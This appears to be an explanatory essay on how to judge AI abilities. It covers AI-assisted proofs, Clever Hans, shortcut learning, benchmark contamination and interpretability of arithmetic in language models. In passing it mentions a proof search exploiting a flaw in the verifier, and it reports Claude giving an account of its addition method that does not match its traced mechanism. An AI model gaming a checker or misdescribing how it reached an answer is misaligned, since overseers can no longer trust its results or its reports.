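The Jacobian conjecture is a similar case, but less is known about how the result was found. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Alpöge posted an AI-found counterexample on the day of the World Cup final in July, and others had verified it by the next morning in London, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The counterexample is remarkably simple, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* suggests that the hard part was finding it among an enormous number of possible maps. At that point, nobody outside had details of the prompts or the model's output. The counterexample could have come from billions of tries or from one good guess, and we can't tell which from the counterexample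 alone.

A written argument is less likely to be correct by luck. Even a five-page proof is far too long to find by blind sampling, because there are too many possible texts, just as there are too many possible conversations for anyone to fill Block's table. If a model produced a correct proof of that length, some process must have selected good candidates, but the proof's short length would not indicate how many drafts the model had discarded.

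### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, says that certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. If so, the count of primes always stays close to its expected value. Alpöge released his proof only as Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and no comments. A prose version had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

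A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved never to accept an invalid proof. These precautions guard against the risk that a long search will find a flaw in the verifier instead of a proof.

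Some long proofs are brute-force checks of thousands of cases by computer, but this one does not seem to be. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest establishes a bound on certain sums over primes. The second uses the bound to show that a whole region contains no zeros, and the third uses a symmetry of the function to place the zeros on the line. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

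Most of the length also turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, five days after the original, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the new proof has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one, and that it passed all the checks. The compact edition is less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. The original's 17 million lines mainly reflected how little anyone had tidied it, so the length of the proof is a poor measure of how intelligent the process of discovery was.

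The best evidence of how the proof came about is Alpöge's own account. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose article Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which took a single prompt. The number of prompts measures how much a person contributed, not how much the machine searched, since a model can try and abandon many approaches before it answers one prompt. The 377 successes also provide little evidence about *p* without the number of problems OpenAI tried.

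Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. An older proof of a related theorem relies on polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and by Maier's account Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which carry information between different families of highly symmetric functions. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*. He works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason for some caution, but he was also giving away credit for the most famous result in his field. He had steered the work towards the right setting first. The proof is therefore evidence about a specialist and a model together, and how well the model would do without him is still uncertain. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers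 $1 million for the problem, has a version of the same difficulty. Its president said that the rules date from before AI and that it has not decided what to do, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pointed out that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. For decades, people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This is a good argument, because a target chosen beforehand cannot be a lucky pick from a long list. However, it does not rule out repeated attempts at that one target, and Anthropic had already published an earlier attempt by Claude in August.

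Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which mentions that attempt, held that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Three months later, that was plainly too low an estimate of their ability to find proofs, whatever one thinks about the rest of a mathematician's work. Forecasters also underestimated the systems. A week before the announcement, the forecast date for a proof on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters update rarely, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. People who knew in general terms how these systems work still had no good way to estimate *p* for a particular problem.

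### What experts find when they read a proof

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It sets a fixed limit, tighter than the one already known, on how far the zeros can lie from the central line. A proof was among OpenAI's October results, and human experts have examined it in detail. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof introduced no new concepts, which surprised mathematicians who had expected to need some. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas came from Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who called the implications "staggering".

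On one reading, this supports Tao's phrase "general cleverness", since the techniques were already in the literature that models learn from. But knowing the techniques doesn't tell a system which ones to combine, or in what order. If a proof needs five techniques in the right order from a stock of a thousand, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and testing one may take a long argument. A system that finds the right combination must be rejecting nearly all the others without trying them. Human mathematicians also mostly combine known ideas, and their colleagues admire them for it.

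Reading a proof can reveal more than its length does about where its ideas came from, but it is still a poor guide to the process that produced it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced on the same day by how well people had "digested" them. The first, about a frictionless fluid, has a proof that people can read. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, has a rough paper whose strategy is clear and follows a route that experts had expected. The proof uses a computer to build an approximate solution and then shows that an exact one lies nearby. The third, the Riemann proof, existed only in Lean. Alpöge worked on all three and used AI heavily each time. The differences in readability depend a good deal on how much people had written up each proof,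 so they are weak evidence that the proofs came from three different kinds of thinking.

A readable paper may not describe the proof that the computer checked. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found the Lean proof released with OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A reader who admired the written argument and relied on the Lean proof would have combined evidence about two different proofs.

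### Is the Riemann proof an empty triumph?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then share those ideas and build on them, and readers could check the proof for themselves. De Toffoli and Duede object that with formal proof, a machine can establish that every step is valid while no person understands the argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, made the point more bluntly in a remark quoted by McBurnett: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

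Tao (2026) raised a related worry in September, before the Navier–Stokes announcement. He thought a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances, since the value of such problems lies largely in the methods people invent while trying to solve them.

Other mathematicians see more in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote about its "new ideas" and looked forward to seeing people explain them. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol, and the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest mental pursuit.

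Work since the announcement has partly answered the objection. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, although the central inequality still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not fully prove. McBurnett lists a 73-page account that states which steps it takes on trust, and reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to families of related functions, though so far only by assuming three published theorems. A result that others can extend so quickly is hardly empty. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that AI did much of this work too, and that extending a result does not prove that a person understands it.

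One can accept this complaint, like De Toffoli and Duede's earlier one about the Navier–Stokes result, and still think the process that found the proof highly intelligent. Readability is more relevant to a narrower prediction about explaining proofs. Explanation has no equivalent of Lean to reject bad attempts, so one would expect a system that improved through generate-and-check to be worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. In his summer 2026 public lecture "Mathematics in the age of AI", Tao judged AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

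Yudkowsky, one of those who expect the method to spread furthest, thinks it should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including parts of AI research. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says companies are interested in mathematics because they see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. The record from 2024 to 2026 supports Yudkowsky's claim for mathematics and programming. It gives much less reason for confidence about tasks such as running a school, where results take years and people disagree about what counts as success.

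In the passages of the lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that mathematicians should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". He neither withdraws nor repeats his December 2025 judgment that AI was approaching cleverness rather than intelligence. The lecture came before the Riemann proof, but Tao does not judge the machine's intelligence in his note on the day of the announcement either. He expected understanding the proof to take some time, and was glad that there was at least a human author to ask.

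## Answers reached through shortcuts, memory or leaked tests

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and nobody can leak a proof that does not exist yet. Most tests of machines have neither protection. The answers may be on the internet, or the questions may contain clues that let a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists encountered this problem when testing a horse, before computers existed.

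### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin who had spent years training him. The horse answered questions by tapping a forefoot and appeared to add, read, spell, recognise musical notes and know the calendar. In September 1904 a commission that included a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers correctly found no trickery, since von Osten believed his horse could think.

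In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series, Hans had to tap the number shown on a card. He was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. In another series, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right.

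Pfungst next looked for the source of the answers. When large blinders kept Hans from seeing the questioner, he was right 2 times in 35. Eventually Pfungst noticed that von Osten unknowingly bent forward very slightly after asking a question and jerked his head up slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

Others had already guessed that Hans was responding to some kind of suggestion, but they had no proof. Pfungst found situations in which the rival explanations predicted different results. When the questioner didn't know the sum, Hans should do as well as usual if he could add, but fail if he was relying on watching the questioner.

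Pfungst ruled out other reasons for failure. He alternated the two kinds of test, so tiredness or distress at strange conditions could not explain the results. The blinders did not cause the failures either, because Hans got 89% of answers right with blinders on when the questioner stepped into view. Pfungst also used his explanation to produce mistakes. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

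Pfungst could conclude that Hans the horse could not do arithmetic because Hans failed when nobody knew the answer. Discovering only that Hans watched the questioner would have left open whether he could also add, just as finding a stolen answer sheet leaves open whether the student knew the material. The same experiments gave good reason to raise the estimate of Hans's eyesight, since he reacted to movements that people missed even when they watched closely.

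### Shortcuts in machine learning

A shortcut is a feature of a test that allows right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. For Hans it was the movement of the questioner's head. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that shortcuts explain many strange failures of neural networks. A network that seems to recognise cows may rely on the grass they usually stand on, and then fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

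In a toy example from the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Researchers usually test a network on examples set aside at random from the same collection, but all three rules would pass such a test, so it wouldn't reveal which one the network had learned. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to new positions, the network did no better than guessing, so it had been using position.

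"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" adapts a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals. Under the adapted rule, nobody should credit a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its behaviour. The rule is useful for deciding what to test next, but it is too easy to apply as a final judgment, because a critic can nearly always think of some clue that might have given the answer away. Researchers can check whether the clue is an adequate explanation by removing it or making it misleading, then seeing whether the machine still answers correctly.

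### A test built around one suspected shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for shortcuts in natural language inference, a task in which a system judges whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system that understood both sentences would answer yes, but so would one that answered yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. The word-matching system would also answer yes, wrongly, if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge".

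McCoy and colleagues suspected that systems used this word-overlap rule because researchers usually trained them on MNLI. Of its roughly 393,000 sentence pairs, 2,158 supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test of 30,000 pairs in which the second sentence always reused words from the first but followed from it only half the time.

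BERT, one of the best language models at the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. Its results on HANS were as follows:

| How the second sentence relates to the first | A misleading pair | Score when the answer is yes | Score when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| It is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
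| It is a complete clause of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would have scored 50% in both columns. BERT scored far below that in the last column, which is much stronger evidence that it used the overlap rule than a merely poor score would be. A system that found the sentences confusing would have made mistakes of both kinds. The people McCoy and colleagues recruited online made both kinds, getting 75% right when the answer was yes and 77% when it was no. Nearly all of BERT's mistakes were the kind the overlap rule predicts. It was wrong every time a pair just swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

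These results showed how BERT performed after training on MNLI, not that it was incapable of the task. Earlier research had found that it could tell subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT got almost everything in HANS right. To test whether it had only memorised the sentence patterns, they repeated the experiment with some patterns left out of training, and the results were mixed. After training on many misleading passive sentences, for instance, BERT rejected every valid passive pair.

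### How later models do

The test is still hard for the old model. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, trained in the usual way, scores 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the pairs where word overlap misleads.

Newer models improved unevenly at first. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families on HANS and two grammar exercises, putting a few worked examples in the prompt instead of retraining the models. Even very large models were prone to relying on surface features, and training on computer code seemed to help more than size did. A year later, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lost in Inference* that the best models scored between 80% and 90% on several inference tests. They also examined 40 of the answers that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had supposedly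 got wrong on MNLI. In every case, the right answer depended to some extent on how one read the sentences.

High scores do not show that a model has stopped using shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from test sentences, so that "The doctor visited the lawyer" would become "The visited the". A person often cannot say what such a sentence implies, yet models kept much of their accuracy. The researchers counted only accuracy above what guessing would score. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a test where guessing scores 33%, for example, the model has kept 37 of its 57 points above guessing, or about 65%. Systems that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, for which people were asked to write sentences that would fool strong models.

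The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied. Or they might have used clues that survive the deletion, such as "not" and "never", which MNLI's writers tended to use to write contradictions. To find out which, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which no model could have seen. Some pairs were in MNLI's style, and others avoided the known clues. With nouns deleted, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs that avoided the clues. The clues can explain this pattern, but memory cannot, because the pairs were new.

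With the sentences intact, however, the same models got 93% to 98% of the clue-free pairs right. The figures are rough, because the new pairs were easier than MNLI and a single volunteer had checked most of them. Still, the models evidently use the clues when they are present but can manage without them. Anyone who had concluded from the shortcut that the models could not draw inferences would have been wrong.

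### Contamination

Unlike a shortcut, which works on any new question that contains the clue, a memorised answer works only on the question it belongs to. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Researchers who have the training data can search it for the test. Madaan and colleagues did this for two models they had trained themselves. They flagged test items that shared runs of eight words or word fragments with the training data, then compared the score on the whole test with the score on the unflagged items. The difference, called the estimated performance gain, was virtually zero on the inference tests. They had flagged much of MNLI, one of these tests, but probably because its first sentences come from public texts, which can appear in training data without the test's questions or answers.

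Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders rely on indirect signs that test questions leaked into it. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for three such signs in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, an audit of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

| What they did | What they found |
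|---|---|
| Searched the web for 513 questions, and flagged a question if the results contained its right answer and more than 30% of its eight-word runs | They flagged 13.8% of questions overall and 18.1% in science and technology |
| Reworded 100 other questions, then described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them | Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% after rewording and 54.5% with indirect descriptions |
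| Hid a wrong answer option, or one word of the question, and asked the models to restore it | On average, 72.5% of questions produced at least one sign of memorisation |

The web search shows that many answers are easy to find online, but not that the models memorised them or scored higher as a result. The audit estimates a performance gain of about four percentage points, which Reddy M and Karmakar calculated rather than measured. They multiplied the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4, so the figure would have been the same even if the models had done no better on the flagged questions than on the rest.

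The rewording experiment is the closest to Pfungst's method, because it changes the wording a model may have memorized and tries to keep the required knowledge the same. Accuracy fell by about 20 points in law and ethics but only 2 in history. However, the average fall is 11.5 points in the paper's breakdown by subject and 7.0 in its breakdown by model, although both should describe the same answers. An indirect description may also make a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. Pfungst could show that blinders alone did not confuse Hans, but the audit has no similar comparison with questions that were new to the models. Memorization also doesn't clearly explain the results by subject. Mathematics belongs to the category with the most flagged questions, yet accuracy there fell by only 5 points.

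The strongest evidence from the third experiment is that models restored a hidden wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time. Some of these could be guesses, since anyone who sees the options 10, 20 and 40 might suggest 30. The 72.5% figure is much weaker evidence because it also counts options that matched only half the words, and any single word that a model restored exactly. A well-read person could fill many such gaps without having seen the exam. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried a similar test on sentence pairs, and their model restored 43% to 70% of the hidden words, but only 23% to 35% when the hidden words appeared nowhere else in the item.

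DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, where guessing would score 25%, and it never restored a word or an option exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the exam in a compressed, conceptual form. It seems more likely that their software misread the model's answers, since DeepSeek had reported that it scored about 91% on MMLU.

The audit is a good reason to trust MMLU less, because a model could have seen many of the questions. It gives much less information about how far to lower the estimate for any particular model.

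### The Erdős problems

A model may also retrieve an answer that its users do not know exists. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. The site marked a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

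The correction removed the reason for thinking that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. There was still good evidence that it could find existing solutions, which can be hard when an old paper states the same problem in other terms. The correction did not show that AI was unable to solve such problems itself. Drawing that conclusion amounts to predicting that AI would fail on any problem without a published solution.

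That prediction soon turned out to be wrong. In January 2026 Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved one of the problems, number 728, more or less by themselves. People who searched the literature found similar results with similar proofs, but not that result. By the spring, Tao had counted about fifty AI-assisted solutions. Bloom's objection was still fair, and a careful literature search is now an obvious step before anyone announces a solution.

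### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for shortcuts more directly in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They gave the models puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule in words, and checked whether it was the rule the puzzle's designers intended.

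When given the grids as text, the best of the models were about as accurate as people, but their stated rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. Accuracy alone therefore overstated how well they understood the puzzles. Their accuracy fell sharply when they were given the grids as images, but they still stated the intended rule in a substantial share of cases and then often failed to apply it correctly, so accuracy understated how well they understood the puzzles in this format.

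A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, because the model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. A stronger test, following McCoy and colleagues, would use new puzzles in which the stated rule and the intended rule produce different grids.

### When a competent system fails

The image puzzles show that failure does not always mean a lack of competence. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for causes of failure outside the competence being tested. In one of their examples, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results because answering a direct question requires an explicit judgment about grammar as well as sensitivity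 to it.

Unequal test conditions can also make comparisons between people and models misleading. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A longer dispute concerns letter puzzles. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested models on puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. If the new alphabet begins *r, d, k, w, b*, the letter after *k* is *w*. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and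 colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which language models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. They reported that a model with such a tool could also solve the shuffled puzzles.

Lewis and Mitchell made a specific prediction that came true, but the counting explanation predicted the same fall. Separating the two explanations required keeping the alphabet shuffled while making the counting easy, as the tool does. The model's recovery suggests that counting caused much of the trouble, although a program written for the puzzle might do some of the reasoning as well as the counting. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of how many letters to move along, but this may not hold them back, especially if they can look back at the alphabet. Whatever the cause, anyone who planned to use those models without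 the tool should have expected them to fail.

Inventing an excuse for a failure is as easy as suspecting a shortcut. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear his unspoken questions, and that the horse failed when something kept the sound from reaching his ears. To demonstrate this, he blocked the supposed sound in 20 tests, and Hans got 95% of them wrong. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound supposedly blocked, and he did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even in his head. If such an excuse is right, the system should fail while the obstacle is there and succeed once it is gone. Unlike von Osten's explanation, the counting explanation did well on a test of this kind.

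### When a suspected shortcut should lower the estimate

These cases support the rule that a suspected shortcut justifies a lower estimate of a system's ability when the shortcut predicts a specific failure and that failure occurs. Pfungst was therefore right to conclude that Hans could not add, and McCoy and colleagues were right to give a lower rating to the BERT model they had trained. The rule does not support the claim that GPT-5's successors can only look up solved problems, or that recent language models need words like "not" to judge an inference.

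A failure is strong evidence that a system relies on a shortcut only if a competent system would probably have avoided it. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to have the ability in question or to rely only on a shortcut. She gives it new questions on which the shortcut produces the wrong answer. A system with only the shortcut would fail them 95% of the time. If a competent system would fail 10% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the system has only the shortcut from 50% to about 90%. If the questions are so awkward that a competent system would fail 60% of the time, a failure raises it only to about 61%.

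The observer must also accept the result if the system passes. A pass on the better questions would lower the probability that it has only the shortcut to about 5%, and she should then think more highly of the system than she did before she suspected it of using one.

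## What researchers find inside neural networks

Pfungst had to work out Hans's method from outside, by changing what the horse could see and counting his taps. Someone with a copy of a neural network can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change any of those numbers and run the network again. But the numbers have no labels, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they do. Their findings have lowered some estimates of what networks can do and raised others. Several of the most detailed findings are about how networks add two numbers.

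### How to identify a mechanism

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a much larger set of units called neurons then transforms it. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the numbers it receives and, when active, adds its output to the token's numbers. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token.

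In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, completes sums such as "226 − 68 =". They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recover the answer from the model's internal numbers. The probes did this reliably only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model. This shows where the answer is present, but not that the model uses what the probes found.

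Researchers use activation patching to learn what information a model uses to produce an answer. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on one arithmetic problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored its internal numbers. They then ran it on another, "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's output with the stored version. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that component carries information that affects the answer. Jenner's team used a form of this method on chess puzzles.

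Nikankin and colleagues patched one component after another and found a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Neurons in the first layer process the two numbers and the minus sign. A few attention heads copy the results to the equals sign, and neurons in the second half of the model raise the score of the answer.

A proposed circuit should also work without the rest of the model. The researchers replaced everything outside it with average values, which removes any information about the particular sum, and calculated what they call faithfulness:

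faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the whole model − score with nothing)

Suppose the right answer scores 1 in the whole model, 0.5 when every part's output is replaced by its average, and 0.98 when only the circuit is left intact. The circuit's faithfulness is then (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues also found an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. However, they used only problems that the model gets right, so the figure is much weaker evidence about why it gets others wrong.

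### Addition on a clock face

The most complete explanations come from tiny networks that do only modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, using about a third of the possible sums. The network soon memorised those sums but failed on the rest. Long afterwards, as training continued, it started to get the others right too.

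When Nanda and colleagues took the network apart, they found that it had learned to place each number at an angle on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 sits at 240° and 7 at 210°. Together they make 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is three o'clock. The network stores an angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

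sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 240° and 210° these come to 0 and 1, the coordinates of three o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. With 113 positions on the circle, the nearest wrong answers score about 0.998, so one circle barely separates them from the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers.

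This method works for sums the network has never seen, so the network generalises across its whole task. The method had begun to form well before the scores on new sums improved. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the memorised answers kept interfering with the general circuit until a later phase of training removed them. Until then, the network had a competence that its test scores did not reflect and that researchers could have found only by looking inside.

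Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that some networks solve the same task with a different method, which they called the Pizza. They called Nanda's method the Clock. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between 8 and 7 is at 225°, and doubling that gives 450°, or three o'clock again. But 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. For points at angles *a* and *b*, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((*a* − *b*)/2)| times the radius, so the signal weakens as the points get closer to being opposite. Using several circles helps, because different pairs are opposite on each one. Two networks with the same score can therefore have different weak spots, and someone who knew which method a network used would know which sums to check first.

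### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Nobody designs a general language model to add, and its training text contains sums mixed in with everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three such models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

In each model, the internal numbers for a quantity had a regular shape. One part grew steadily with the quantity, like a position on a ruler. The rest behaved like four dials that complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix. In GPT-J, which they studied most closely, 36 + 59 would go roughly like this:

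1. The model sets the ruler and dials for 36 at the token "36", and those for 59 at the token "59".
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both settings to the equals sign.
3. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the settings for the total.
4. Neurons in layers 19 to 27 read those settings and raise the scores of the answers that match.

| Dial turns once every | Setting for 36 | Setting for 59 | Setting for 95 | Would 85 match too? |
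|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | No |

The numbers 85, 95 and 105 differ only on the ruler and the slowest dial, so a small error there should move the answer by exactly ten. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to ten or more, which is evidence against Kantamneni and Tegmark's first suspicion, that the model was forgetting to carry. The model's final scores for possible answers rose and fell with a period of ten, with a slight tilt towards smaller numbers.

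Without the dials, a ruler would not be precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's internal representations of numbers, and the fit was almost perfect (an *R*² of 0.997). But for totals under 100, adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time.

To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers used the helix formula to calculate the internal numbers for a quantity, then patched those in place of the real ones. At the best layer, this had about 86% of the effect of patching in the real numbers. The effect vanished when they fitted the formula to quantities in a scrambled order, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. They could not isolate how the neurons in step 3 do the addition itself, turning two settings into one, but they suspect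 the neurons use the trigonometric identities above.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) that graphs how a model's internal parts influence one another on a given prompt. They found parallel paths. One estimates the total. Another works out the last digit, using a part that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, only 95 is left.

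The ruler and the slow dial could supply the rough size, and the ten-unit dial the last digit, so the two accounts fit together. Neither resembles the school method of carrying the one, though Claude described that method when asked how it had got the answer.

### What "a bag of heuristics" implies

Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama models, but described their findings very differently. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised sums. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to do the arithmetic, and 91% of these followed a rule that a person could recognise. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range.

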